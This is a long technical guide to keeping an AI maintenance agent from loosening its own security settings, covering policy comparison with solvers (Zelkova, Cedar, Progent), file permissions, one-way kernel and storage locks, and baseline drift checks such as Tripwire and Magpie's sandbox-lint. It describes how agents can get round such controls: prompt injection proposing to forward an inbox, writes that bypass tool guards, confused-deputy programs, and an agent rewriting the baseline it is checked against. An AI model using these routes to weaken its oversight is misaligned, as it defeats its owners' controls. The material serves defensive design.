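Only step 3 determines whether the agent may make a permissions change without review. Step 5 separates loosenings from mixed changes to help the person who reviews the rest. If the solver runs out of time, that person should review the change too.

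Backes and colleagues give an example in which the policy with an explicit ban is the looser one, which a quick reading could miss. Policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The solver proves that Y allows everything X allows. Y also lets students read the class roster and lets a stranger read the answers, neither of which X allows.

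A change that a solver classes as equivalent can still loosen a safeguard. Suppose the shop's firewall permits only web traffic and file transfers, and an older rule also blocks mail explicitly. The older rule is redundant, so a solver would class its removal as no change. A month later, the owner approves a request to permit all traffic to the backup host. Mail to that host now gets through, whereas the older rule would have blocked it if deny rules take priority. Under the definition of a loosening as anything that removes a check, the deletion should have gone to a person. A solver-based direction check should therefore also compare the lists of deny rules and hold any change that removes or narrows one.

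### Zelkova and IAM Access Analyzer

Backes and colleagues' tool, Zelkova, returns one of the four verdicts, or "unknown" if it can't handle a construct or the solvers time out. In 2018, AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and it answered 99% of a sample of a million queries within 160 milliseconds.

That speed is impressive, because wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. The two standard solvers that Zelkova uses can both fail on questions that look simple, such as whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. The team wrote an extension of one solver for these cases and runs all three side by side. In a sample of two million checks, the extension was the fastest only 525 times, but in those cases the other two would often never have finished.

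Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, reports that Zelkova now runs a billion times a day and describes it as sound but not complete. Soundness means that when the tool finds no new access, there is none. Because it is not complete, it may also report new access that does not exist. A tighten-only rule needs only soundness, since a false alarm just takes some of a person's time.

Since 2023, customers have been able to run this kind of comparison themselves through IAM Access Analyzer, a permissions-checking service. The service runs on Zelkova, according to HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020). The user submits an existing policy and a new version. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the update allows no new access, and FAIL means that it "might allow new access". The word "might" is consistent with a tool that is sound but incomplete. AWS's *IAM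 Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests running the check automatically whenever a developer commits a policy, which would also suit an agent. AWS charges for each check.

The main limit is that the service compares two versions of one policy, while real access often depends on several. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning* points out that preventing privilege escalation, where someone uses a modest permission to obtain a greater one, often requires analyzing how resources in different services relate to each other. For example, an agent that can assign a powerful role to a server it controls can use that role's permissions through the server. Comparing versions of the agent's policy would show the agent gaining the ability to assign the role. But if the agent already had that ability, the comparison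 would not show a later change that gives the role more power, because that change appears in a different policy.

AWS also suggests comparing each new version with a fixed reference policy that sets the most access anyone may have. Unlike a tighten-only rule, a fixed reference of 5 failed logins would let an agent that had cut the limit to 3 during an attack raise it back to 5 without asking. This is more convenient, and the settings could never become laxer than the owner had approved. But an attacker could also persuade the agent to undo its emergency measures during the attack, so the owner may prefer tighten-only for some settings.

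### Cedar and the question of trusting the checker

A direction check is itself software, and an error in the translation to logic could make a loosening look like a tightening. Cedar's developers have done the most to address this. They designed the language so that an exact translation is possible, and proved their translation correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

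In 2025 AWS released Cedar Analysis, a set of tools that includes a command for comparing policies. AWS describes the command as a reference implementation, meant for learning and experiments. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates it on a photo-sharing site, where one long policy lets people view and comment on photos they own and on image files that aren't private. A developer splits this policy into three shorter ones, the last of which forbids access to private files. The new version is easier to read and looks equivalent, but the command reports it as less permissive because the ban also applies to the owners of private files. Under a tighten-only rule, an agent could make this change on its own and lock every user out of their own private photos.

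Torlak extended the proofs to whole analyses. One of these checks whether every request that one set of policies allows is also allowed by another, which is the test for a tightening. The proofs cover soundness and completeness for five analyses, and developing them exposed subtle bugs in the translation. They assume that the solver is correct. AWS has rewritten the analyses in a faster language for a production service, and tests that version daily against the proved one on random inputs. In a demonstration on eight sample applications, the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve.

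Even a proved comparison of two policies doesn't cover the data that decisions also depend on. In one of Torlak's examples, a rule lets all users take introductory computer-science courses, so moving a course into the computer-science category can open it to everyone even if the rule doesn't change. An agent that can't loosen a policy may still be able to edit the group memberships or categories the policy relies on. These memberships and categories belong in the protected set for the same reason that `/etc/hosts` does.

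### Progent: the same test for an agent's tools

The closest match to a tighten-only rule for AI agents comes from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, which applies the solver test to the tools an agent may use. A Progent policy lists permitted calls and conditions on their arguments, such as sending chat messages only to Alice. Forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule permits. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. After each proposal, the solver tests whether

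A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If so, the update takes effect automatically. If not, it needs approval, and this includes mixed updates, because the test asks only whether the new set fits inside the old one.

The design is a response to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In the main example, an agent is summarizing a user's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model that maintains the policy might follow this instruction and propose to permit the forwarding. The solver would still find a call that the new policy permits and the old one refused, so the permission couldn't take effect unnoticed. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

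Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as banking and email, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. These figures are weak evidence of how well the direction check works, because in those runs Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver classed the updates but stopped none of them, so the protection came from the policies that the language model wrote. The first policy alone, with no updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

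Among the automatic approval settings, refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack rate, slightly below that of approving them all. Human review brought the rate to zero. The direction check therefore adds some protection, though this benchmark left little room for improvement. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so interruptions were infrequent. But those were office tasks done by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a maintenance agent may well ask for approval more often, since repairs tend to need access that nobody planned for.

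*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the policy, because a hostile tool result could then relax the restrictions. The objection is fair for any system in which the model's update takes effect directly. The solver test resolves it only if someone reviews the expansions instead of letting them be approved automatically.

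Progent also lets an organisation add a fixed policy above the changing one. In Shi and colleagues' algorithm, calls that the fixed policy explicitly forbids stay forbidden, but calls it doesn't mention pass to the changing policy, which may allow them. This is weaker than the guarantee they state, that the combination can never allow a call outside the fixed policy's allowed set. An owner who relied on this layer would therefore have to write out the prohibitions and not assume that unmentioned calls are blocked.

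The larger gap for a maintenance agent is that Progent compares calls but not their effects. "Run `backup.sh`" is the same call before and after the agent rewrites the script. If the policy lets the agent edit that file, the agent can make the script do almost anything without changing the set of permitted calls.

### Soni's policy lattice

An agent that proposes a change usually describes it too, and the description may be wrong or misleading. Soni writes that in Antahkarana, the runtime behind the "monotone tightening" rule, a "policy lattice" mechanically determines whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, whatever the proposer claims.

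A lattice is a partial order with an extra property: any two elements have a closest common bound above them and another below. Soni doesn't spell out the order. But with little more than thresholds and blocked categories to compare, a natural version is easy to write down. Let a policy be a pair (*t*, *B*), where *t* is the risk score at which the system notifies someone and *B* is the set of blocked categories. Then (*t*′, *B*′) is at least as strict as (*t*, *B*) when

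*t*′ ≤ *t* and *B* ⊆ *B*′

The loosest policy that is at least as strict as both is (min(*t*, *t*′), *B* ∪ *B*′). If two proposals arrived at once, one lowering the threshold and the other blocking a category, the system could adopt this combination and keep both changes. One advantage of letting the agent set only a threshold and a list of blocked categories is that comparing two policies doesn't require a solver.

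A change that the lattice classes as a tightening must still go through a fixed series of tests, which the agent can't modify, before it takes effect. These include a collection of prompt-injection attacks and a comparison of missed detections and false alarms under the old and new policies. The system also checks each proposal's predicted effects against a set of recorded cases.

In Soni's demonstration, the system reviewed evidence of near misses and proposed lowering its notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. More actions would trigger a notification at the lower threshold, so the lattice classed the change as a tightening. The change passed the tests, and the system applied it without human involvement.

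This demonstration shows that the whole sequence can run from evidence to adoption, but it covers about the easiest case possible, a change to one number with a known direction in a test that Soni designed and graded. It doesn't include a loosening or a mixed change, and a mixed change would have tested the lattice much better.

Whether one threshold is stricter than another also depends on the learned component that produces the scores. A threshold of 0.59 is stricter than 0.80 only while the scores keep their meaning. If an update halved every score, an action that used to score 0.90 would score 0.45. The old threshold of 0.80 would have caught the action before the update, but the new threshold of 0.59 would now let it pass without a notification. The scorer therefore belongs in the protected set along with the threshold. Nobody can list everything a learned scorer will do, so any change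 to it should probably go to a person.

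## Stopping the agent from writing to protected files

An agent that can write directly to the firewall's rule file can bypass the direction check, so the owner needs a barrier that either sends edits through the check or blocks them. From weakest to strongest, the barrier can be an instruction in the agent's prompt, a guard in front of its tools, the operating system's file permissions, or a separate account that owns the rules. Most real systems combine several of these.

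### An instruction in the prompt

An instruction such as "do not edit the firewall rules" makes the model less likely to edit them but does not block the edit. The instruction can fail if a long session pushes it out of the model's input, if the model misinterprets it as allowing an exception for a repair, or if instructions in a web page override it. It also has no effect on programs that the agent starts.

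It is still worth instructing the agent not to write to protected files. An agent that knows a file is off limits can report the problem immediately instead of spending an hour trying to write to it. But the owner shouldn't count on the instruction to protect the file.

### A guard on the agent's tools

A tool guard is software that checks each of the agent's tool calls, such as a shell command or a file edit, before it runs. The standard policy of Rampart, one such guard, blocks both commands that change Rampart's own rules and edits to the directory that holds them. It blocks even commands that add restrictions, because the same command can also remove them, so the agent can't tighten the rules either.

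A tool guard can miss changes to a protected file because some changes don't arrive as tool calls, and the text of a call may not show what it will do. As with OpenParallax's file check, a short command can start a program whose own writes never appear as tool calls. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* lists this as a known limit of NemoClaw, whose scanners can intercept tool calls but not arbitrary writes to the file system. A tool guard therefore does not meet the requirement that a reference monitor check every attempt.

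Rampart's main defence is to look for forbidden phrases anywhere in a command. Rampart claims that this catches every attempt to wrap a forbidden command inside another, but text matching cannot guarantee that, because differently worded commands can have the same effect. The method can also block harmless commands that contain one of the phrases.

The guard also has to be running. Rampart acknowledges that if the guard crashes or someone disables it, an agent running under the same user account can reach the files directly.

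Ouroboros, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, had a related problem in some early benchmark runs, where only file path conventions separated the agent's work from the operator's files. The runs inherited the operator's home directory, so a retried task could leave files on the operator's real desktop. Razzhigaev and colleagues fixed this by giving later runs their own directories, but they say complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox.

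### Operating-system permissions

On Linux, every file has an owner and a set of permissions, and the kernel checks them whenever a program opens the file. The check applies whatever language the program is written in and however it was started, so permissions block writes that a tool guard misses. They also cover tools that the agent makes for itself. Wei and colleagues recommend that "creating capabilities must not confer authority", and permissions achieve this for files, because a new tool runs with only the rights of the agent's account.

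File permissions protect a file only if the agent's account doesn't own it and has no administrator rights. On Unix-like systems, the right to delete or replace a file also normally depends on the permissions of the directory that contains it. In NemoClaw, for example, the administrator account owns the directory that holds NemoClaw's own state, and the agent can write only to certain items inside it, according to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening*.

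A maintenance agent often has administrator rights because installing software usually requires them, and these rights normally let it override file permissions. Even without them, an agent may be able to use a program with more privileges to change a protected file. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. For example, if the agent asks a backup program with full access to restore a directory containing the firewall rules, the program might replace the current rules with an old copy.

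Permissions also can't enforce a tighten-only rule. The kernel decides whether an account may write to a file regardless of the content of the edit, so the agent can make either any edit or none.

### A separate account that owns the rules

To allow only tightenings, the owner can put the protected files under a separate account and run a small service there. The agent can't write to the files, but it can send the service a request:

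1. The agent describes the change it wants.
2. The service reads the current file and works out what the new version would be.
3. The service runs the direction check on the two versions.
4. If the change is a tightening, the service writes it. Otherwise it holds the change for the owner.

The agent should send only the change, because a complete new file can undo another change. Suppose the shop's lockout limit and host list are in the same file. One copy of the agent proposes cutting the limit from 5 to 3, and another proposes removing the backup host. If each sends a complete file based on last night's version, both files are stricter than that version. But if the service writes the file without the backup host last, the limit goes back to 5. The service has to finish one request before it starts the next, and compare each request with the current file.

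For production use, Rampart recommends running its service and the agent under separate accounts. The service account owns the policies and audit logs, and the agent communicates with the service over a local connection. If the service stops, the file permissions still prevent the agent from writing to the policies and logs.

The same arrangement can let the shop's agent work without administrator rights. An updater service could hold those rights and accept only requests to install the current version of a named package. A malicious package could then make the updater a confused deputy by running its installation script with the updater's rights, so protecting the package sources and the signature check matters even more.

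This arrangement assumes that the agent can't take over the service's account or impersonate the service. NemoClaw's standard setup doesn't fully meet that condition inside the sandbox, where the agent shares a user account with its supervisor and gateway processes. NVIDIA warns that the agent can therefore send signals to those processes or impersonate them, and that a health check shows only that a service is available, not which process is providing it. The sandbox still confines the agent, supervisor and gateway.

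Most of the remaining failures are errors in the service, such as a direction check that misclassifies an edit, or mistakes by the person who approves requests. These failures are preferable because the code that needs checking is much smaller than the agent.

### Locks that turn only one way

Some operating systems and storage services provide no ordinary way to loosen particular settings, so they enforce a tighten-only rule without checking whether each change tightens or loosens a setting.

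| Mechanism | What it covers | Permits | Refuses | Who can still reset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSD securelevel | The whole machine | Raising the level | Lowering it | The startup process, `init` |
| Linux `no_new_privs` | A process and everything it starts | Switching it on | Switching it off | Nobody for that process, but whoever launches the agent can start a new one without it |
| Linux seccomp | Same | Adding a filter | Removing one | Same |
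| Linux Landlock | Same | Adding a layer of restrictions | Removing one | Same |
| Linux append-only attribute | One file | Adding to the end | Changing or deleting what is there | An administrator, at any time |
| Amazon S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | One stored version of a file | Extending the retention period | Shortening it | Nobody, short of closing the AWS account |
| Google Cloud Storage, locked retention policy | Every file in a storage bucket | Extending the retention period | Shortening or removing it | Nobody |

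**Securelevel.** BSD operating systems have a security level that restricts even the superuser, the administrator account that can override ordinary permissions. NetBSD's *secmodel_securelevel(9)* describes its purpose as protecting code and data from modification "even by the super-user". OpenBSD's *securelevel* has levels from −1 to 2, and a machine normally runs at level 1, where nobody can remove the flags that make system files unchangeable or append-only. At level 2, nobody can alter the firewall rules or set the clock backwards, and the clock restriction helps keep log times trustworthy.

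The security level itself can only be tightened, but most of the settings it controls cannot be tightened or loosened. At level 2, an agent that noticed an attack could not add a firewall rule to block it. A few settings can still be tightened. At level 1, OpenBSD forbids raising the two settings that give access to the kernel's debugger, but allows lowering them to zero, which shuts it off. This restriction is needed because the debugger can change the security level.

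On OpenBSD, the level is 0 while the machine starts up and while it is in single-user mode, which administrators use for repairs. Lowering the level on FreeBSD requires a restart, according to O'Reilly's *System Security Profiles and Kernel Security (securelevel)*. On both systems, the files that control startup need protection too, because they run before the level goes up.

On Linux, `no_new_privs` stops a process from gaining rights by starting a program such as `sudo`, which normally runs with more rights than the account that started it. It doesn't take away rights that the process already has, so the agent has to start under an ordinary account. It would also stop the shop's agent from using `sudo`, which is another reason to have a separate updater.

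Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, such as opening a file or loading a driver. A filter can block a whole type of request, but it can't examine the file name in a request, so it can't protect one file and leave others writable. Landlock can, because a process uses it to list the files and directories it needs and what it may do with them, and the kernel refuses other access of the same kinds.

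Seccomp and Landlock never replace an old restriction with a new one. The kernel keeps all of them, and an action must satisfy every one:

Allow = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

where Fᵢ is the set of actions that the *i*th restriction permits. Adding another restriction can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged, even if the new one is badly written or comes from an attacker. Progent needs a solver because each update replaces the previous policy. If it kept the old policy in force beside the new one, it could accept any update without comparing them, but then nobody could grant the agent new access without starting again.

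An added restriction could still break the lower bound on permissions, which needs its own check.

On Linux, an administrator can remove a file's append-only attribute at any time, so it doesn't restrain an agent with administrator rights. SlowMist's guide uses a similar attribute to lock its nightly audit script, so the agent can unlock the script on its own. On OpenBSD, even an administrator can't remove the equivalent flags while the system's security level is 1 or higher.

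An append-only file can still let the agent loosen the baseline. For example, if the file lists permitted hosts, adding a line loosens the firewall. If the file can contain only bans, and bans always override permissions, the agent can add restrictions but not remove them. Making that file append-only therefore enforces the tighten-only rule without a check on whether each change tightens or loosens the baseline.

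Cloud retention locks suit the shop's logs well because the storage provider enforces them, whatever rights the agent has on the shop's own machine. Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, offers two modes. In governance mode, accounts with a special permission can shorten a retention period, while in compliance mode nobody can, including the account's owner.

If the agent's account lacks the special permission, governance mode is closer to the tighten-only rule, which lets a person approve a loosening. Compliance mode protects the logs better if an attacker takes over the owner's account, but no one can undo a mistake. If the agent means to extend retention to 120 days and types 1,200, the shop must keep and pay for more than three years of customer data. An owner who lets an agent use compliance mode should set a maximum retention period.

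The two providers also treat future logs differently. Each S3 lock applies to an existing version of a file. The default period for new files is a separate setting, which an account with the right permission can still shorten. Google's locked policy applies to the whole bucket, including files that arrive later, so it better suits a rule such as "keep logs for at least 90 days."

### An edit on Ouroboros's commit path

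Ouroboros's own code has to remain editable, so locking it completely would defeat the purpose. Instead, the system reviews each change before committing it, which means recording it in the project's history for later tasks to use. Suppose the agent wants its download tool to try three times before giving up:

1. The agent edits the tool and stages the change, which marks it for the next commit.
2. Preflight checks with fixed rules examine the version number, the boundaries on data and the size of the code.
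3. The system takes a fingerprint, or hash, of the staged change.
4. A panel of language models reviews the change against the agent's constitution. If too few of them respond, the system can't record a clean pass.
5. The system takes a second fingerprint. If it differs from the first, the commit stops.
6. If the fingerprints match and the panel has approved the change, the system commits it.

The second fingerprint catches changes made during the review. For example, while the panel considers the three attempts, another task might edit the same tool so that it no longer checks certificates. Without the second fingerprint, that edit could enter the commit under the panel's approval even though the reviewers never saw it. In Razzhigaev and colleagues' design, every new write also invalidates earlier reviews, so the agent can't reuse an old approval.

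Matching fingerprints show only that the reviewed change and the final change are the same. If the agent had removed the certificate check before the review, the fingerprints would still match, and the panel would have to notice the removal. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent. The files could also change between the second fingerprint and the commit, which a system can prevent by building the commit directly from the contents it fingerprinted.

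The owner's settings determine how much protection the path gives. *Light* mode would block the edit to the download tool, and only *pro* would let a similar edit to a governance file reach the reviewers. The separate context mode setting controls how much the reviewers look at. In *max*, an additional reviewer considers the whole repository, including prompts and how the parts depend on each other, a step the system skips in *low*.

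The additional reviewer matters when a change in one file weakens a check in another. For example, the agent might raise a default limit, which may look harmless because the security check that uses the limit is in a different file. With *pro* and *low*, protection against a bad edit to a governance file depends mainly on a panel reading the changed lines. This is the weakest combination for protected files, so an owner who needs *pro* should probably also use *max*.

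Ouroboros can also delegate work to subagents, which can't commit changes to the live system. They work on separate copies, and the parent agent checks which protected files they have touched before combining the results.

Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't need another review, because the system already reviewed that version. This is sensible after a crash, when waiting for a panel could keep the agent offline. But a rollback can break the tighten-only rule. If the agent lowered a limit on Tuesday and the system returns to Monday's version, the old, higher limit comes back. Keeping protected settings outside the code that rolls back would avoid this.

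### What NemoClaw fixes when it creates a sandbox

NemoClaw fixes the controls in place before the agent starts, so some edits need no review. The kernel and OpenShell, the NVIDIA sandbox software that NemoClaw runs on, enforce most of these controls from outside the agent's process.

| Control | Can it change while the sandbox runs? |
|---|---|
| Which paths the agent may read or write | No, the operator has to create a new sandbox |
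| Limits on processes and privileges | No, the operator has to create a new sandbox |
| Who may connect to the gateway | No, the operator sets this during installation |
| Which hosts the agent may reach | Yes, by the operator |
| Which AI model the agent uses | Yes, by the operator |

NVIDIA says that even the user can't change the file-system rules while the sandbox is running. This is stricter than a tighten-only rule, since nobody can tighten the rules either.

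The network rules are more flexible. They can specify both which program may connect and which host it may reach, so an owner could allow only the package manager to contact the packages host. OpenShell hashes each program when that program first uses the network and denies access if someone later replaces the program. If the operator approves a new host at the agent's request, the host stays allowed until the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox. If the shop used NemoClaw, approving the download host for one update would therefore leave it reachable after the update had finished.

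NemoClaw's "Personal" network tier lets every program in the sandbox reach almost any address on the two standard web ports. NVIDIA says an operator can't remove this tier from an existing sandbox and has to create a new one to restore narrower rules, so the setting works in the opposite direction from a tighten-only rule.

NVIDIA's documents disagree about whether the agent can change its own configuration. *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (June 12, 2026) describes the configuration directory as immutable and says that even an agent misled by prompt injection can't relax its own policy. But *Understand Filesystem Controls* says that the directory starts out writable, so the agent can install skills and manage its own settings. The directory is inside `/sandbox`, one of the two places where the agent can write. *Sandbox Image Hardening* calls the writable default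 intentional.

The claim about policy is still reasonable for controls that OpenShell or the kernel enforces, because changing the configuration directory doesn't change them, but it doesn't hold for settings in the directory itself. *Understand Filesystem Controls* warns that the agent could redirect its model requests to an attacker-controlled server, although the network rules would still have to permit the connection. An owner should therefore assume that the agent can edit its configuration unless someone has locked it.

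The operator can lock the protected files from the host machine. NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability* calls this raising the "shields", and the agent can neither raise nor lower them. When lowering them for maintenance, the operator can set a timer that raises them again. Locking also replaces each protected file with a fresh copy, so a program that already had the old file open can't use that access to change the new one.

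Even the fixed controls depend on the machine. NemoClaw uses Landlock for its file-system rules, but if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, it silently runs without it. Only ordinary permissions and the container's read-only directories then protect the files. If NemoClaw can't remove some of the agent's dangerous privileges, it normally logs a warning and continues, but the operator can set it to not start instead. That setting is better for an unattended agent, and the operator should check that the kernel supports Landlock before relying on it.

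Locking the configuration prevents the agent from weakening its red lines, but it also prevents the agent from recording lessons in the locked directories. These are its memory directory and its workspace, where OpenClaw keeps AGENTS.md. The agent can still work because the session records stay writable. Splitting the file, as OpenParallax does, would allow the agent to record lessons there only if the lock covered just the red lines.

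## Checking live settings against an approved baseline

Blocking the agent's writes doesn't prevent drift from other causes, such as upgrades and forgotten maintenance changes, so owners also compare the live settings with the security baseline on a schedule or whenever someone proposes a change. This comparison can detect drift from any cause, though it can't prevent it.

1. Record the approved state at a time when there is good reason to trust it.
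2. Read the live state.
3. Compare the two.
4. Classify each difference as stricter, laxer or mixed.
5. Respond by failing the proposed change, alerting a person or restoring the approved value.

### Hashing whole files

The simplest comparison checks only whether each file has changed. Tripwire, a free tool for Unix systems, has worked this way since 1992. Kim and Spafford wrote it after a series of break-ins in which administrators struggled to find all the back doors the intruders had left (Kim and Spafford, 1993, *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*). Thousands of sites were using it by early 1994 (Kim and Spafford, 1994, *Experiences with Tripwire*).

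The administrator lists the files and directories to monitor. For each file, Tripwire records details such as the owner, permissions, size and modification time, along with a hash of the contents. On later runs, it collects the same information and reports any difference. The hash has to be long enough that an intruder can't alter a file and keep the same hash. Kim and Spafford could match a 16-bit hash of the Unix login program in 0.42 seconds on an ordinary workstation. With a 128-bit hash, 130 workstations searched for several weeks without finding a match.

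A hash shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change made it stricter. In the shop, adding the download host to the firewall's rule file, removing the backup host and correcting a typo in a comment would all produce the same report. This works for a program or a script, where any unexpected change is worth checking. It works less well for a settings file that the agent may tighten, because every legitimate tightening would also raise an alarm. Kim and Spafford warn that long reports full of unimportant changes make it easier to miss an important one.

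Tripwire's remedy is to let the administrator choose which details matter for each file. One of its templates, for logs that should only grow, ignores an increase in size but reports a decrease. This is a very limited check on the direction of a change, and it works because size has an obvious order.

Monitoring whole files can reveal that a setting was changed and then restored, which a comparison of current settings would miss. Kim and Spafford print a sample report on `.rhosts`, a file that lists machines whose users may log in without a password. The report shows only new timestamps, which suggests that someone wrote to the file but left its contents as they were. An agent that added a host to the shop's firewall, installed the update and removed the host again would leave the same sign. This evidence is weak because administrator rights are usually enough to fake a timestamp.

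### Comparing individual settings

To tell whether a change tightened or loosened a setting, the check has to read the file as a list of settings and compare each one with its approved value, using the order of strictness the owner recorded for that setting. The response can then differ for tightening and loosening.

| Live setting compared with the baseline | Example in the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|
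| Same | Lockout after 5 failed logins | None |
| Stricter | Lockout after 3 | Report it and leave it in place |
| Laxer | Lockout after 10 | Alert the owner and restore 5 |
| Mixed | Download host added, backup host missing | Remove the download host and ask about the backup host |
| Missing or unreadable | No lockout line in the file | Alert the owner and treat it as laxer |

If a check automatically resets every changed setting to its approved value, it would undo even deliberate tightening, such as an emergency cut in the lockout limit. Under a tighten-only rule, the check should restore only the settings that have become laxer than the baseline.

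Kim and Spafford decided that Tripwire should only report changes, never make them. They discuss another tool, ATP, that could lock a changed file so that ordinary users couldn't open it. They doubted the value of this because a false alarm could trigger the lock, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately to take a service offline. Restoring one lockout limit is much safer than locking a file, but the agent should still tell the owner, because if the setting drifts again the next night, something is changing it.

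A settings comparison covers only the settings it was written to read. If an upgrade introduces an option that lets some accounts skip the lockout, a check that looks only at the lockout limit will report no drift, whereas a hash of the file would change. The check should therefore refer any setting it was not written to read to a person.

### Apache Magpie's sandbox-lint

Open-source maintainers use the Apache Magpie framework to run AI agents on their own computers, for work such as reviewing code and handling security reports. Its *sandbox-lint* describes a linter (a program that examines files for mistakes without running them) for the file that configures Claude Code's sandbox and permissions. The linter runs whenever a pull request (a proposed change to the project) changes that file, the approved baseline or the linter's own code.

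The lint first tests for parity, meaning every setting must match the baseline. It ignores the order of entries in lists such as permitted hosts, but any addition or removal fails. This is stricter than a tighten-only rule because the lint rejects even a tightening unless the same pull request changes the baseline.

It then tests the settings against invariants that don't depend on the baseline. These include:

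- the sandbox is on;
- the agent's commands can't read the home directory by default, and none of the exceptions covers the places where cloud and login credentials usually are;
- every location that commands can write to is also one they can read;
- the list of permitted hosts doesn't contain a wildcard that matches every host;
- no setting turns off permission prompts altogether.

A few invariants keep the system usable by setting a lower bound on permissions. For example, one rejects a combination of read and write paths that would make every shell command fail.

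Finally, the lint applies the invariants to the baseline itself. If *L* is the live settings, *B* the baseline, and *I*(*x*) means that *x* satisfies every invariant, a pull request passes only when

L = B, I(L) and I(B)

Parity alone would let someone switch off the sandbox in both files at once, because the files would still match. The invariants prevent this. *I*(*B*) follows from the other two conditions, so testing the live settings would already catch the change. Testing the baseline as well is still worthwhile, because Magpie also derives some of the rules for Antigravity, another coding agent, from that file. A bad baseline could weaken those rules.

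### Two edits and one review

Many changes can loosen the baseline without breaking an invariant. For example, a pull request could add another named host to both files, and the lint would pass because the files match and the new entry isn't a wildcard. Only a reviewer can decide whether the agent should be able to reach that host.

Magpie requires matching edits to the settings and the baseline in one pull request, which its documentation describes as "two files, two edits, one review surface." This makes an accidental loosening much less likely, because a setting that someone changed for convenience and committed by mistake will fail the parity check. It does little against a deliberate change, because an agent that can edit one file can often edit the other.

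The arrangement therefore depends on someone reading the pull request. Apache Magpie's threat model, which lists what the project does and doesn't protect against, states that this isn't currently guaranteed. The main branch's rules require automated checks to pass, but the project has suspended the requirement for a second person's approval while it works on distributing its plugins. Until it restores that requirement, the invariants are the only part of the arrangement that stops a matching pair of bad edits without relying on a person to catch them.

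A failure report from GitHub Actions, the service that runs Magpie's checks, records a mismatch between the live settings and the baseline. An agent had renamed a configuration directory throughout the project and updated the baseline and the lint's code to match. Claude Code blocked the agent from editing the live settings, where two entries still had the old name, so the lint failed until a person could change them by hand.

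The change was harmless, but the protection was backwards, because the agent couldn't edit the live settings but could rewrite the baseline that defines what they should be. If a person then edits the settings just to make the failing check pass, they have approved the agent's new baseline, perhaps without reading it. Claude Code protects its own settings directory by default, but the baseline is in an ordinary project directory, so the owner has to add it to the protected set. The lint's code belongs there too, since it contains the invariants.

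### When the file matches but the system doesn't

The lint checks the project's shipped settings in pull requests, but a maintainer can change their local copy without opening one. Magpie's threat model describes someone who gives the agent access to a directory of credentials while debugging a login problem and forgets to undo it, so the next agent session can read the credentials. The project accepts this risk as unavoidable, but says it would reconsider if there were a mechanism to attest to the sandbox configuration actually in use.

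Claude Code combines a user's own settings with the project's shared settings and a private file for that checkout. Sandbox-lint can check some of these layers together, but no check on a pull request can detect later changes to a contributor's private file.

A settings file can be correct and still not take effect as written. An older guide, Apache's *Secure agent setup*, describes a case where the lists of readable and writable locations both contained a dot, which stands for the current project. Claude Code applied the dot for writing but silently dropped it for reading, so the agent's commands could write to the project but not read from it. The settings file was exactly as the project intended, so comparing files would not have revealed the problem. This bug made the sandbox too strict, but the same comparison would also miss a bug that made it too lax.

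Apache Magpie's *RFC AI 0002*, a proposal for a secure setup, offers partial remedies, including a status line that shows the state of the sandbox and a warning whenever a command bypasses it. A separate diagnostic tool tests a running session, for example by trying to reach services that the sandbox should block. The shop could run a similar test each night by trying to connect to a host outside the permitted three. If the connection succeeds, the firewall isn't working, regardless of what the rule file contains.

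Sandbox-lint also can't prove that an arbitrary command is safe to run without a prompt. It recognises common forms of dangerous permission and checks commands that run outside the sandbox against a short list of permitted ones, which a project can extend. Even a permitted command is only as safe as the files it loads. According to the documentation, this part of the lint is a backstop and people should review new permissions on their merits, which seems right.

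Whether a missing setting is a problem also depends on the product. Sandbox-lint reports a missing permission policy for the coding agent OpenCode but not for Kiro, another coding agent, because Kiro asks the user by default.

### Re-baselining

After a planned upgrade, the owner has to update the baseline or the same warnings will return every night. Kim and Spafford found that administrators considered updating the database one of Tripwire's most important features, because files kept changing for unforeseen reasons.

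The check reports any host that the firewall permits but the baseline does not list. Updating the baseline to match the firewall's current settings is dangerous because the check then has nothing to report, even if the shop's firewall now permits a fourth host that nobody approved.

Later checks will also treat the extra host as approved, although nobody approved it, because the new baseline includes it. If the owner notices the host and removes it, the live settings will be stricter than the baseline. The agent could then add the host again without the comparison showing any drift, and any tool that restores "missing" settings from the baseline may put it back.

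An owner can add an unapproved setting to the baseline without any bad intent. Suppose an intruder raises the lockout limit to 50 on Friday, and on Saturday the owner installs a planned upgrade and records a new baseline of the whole system. The new baseline will include the intruder's limit, even though the owner approved only the upgrade.

A safer update goes as follows:

1. Run the comparison before the upgrade and resolve every difference.
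2. Install the upgrade.
3. Run the comparison again and list what changed.
4. Have a person accept or reject each difference.
5. Update only the entries that the person accepted, and keep the old record.

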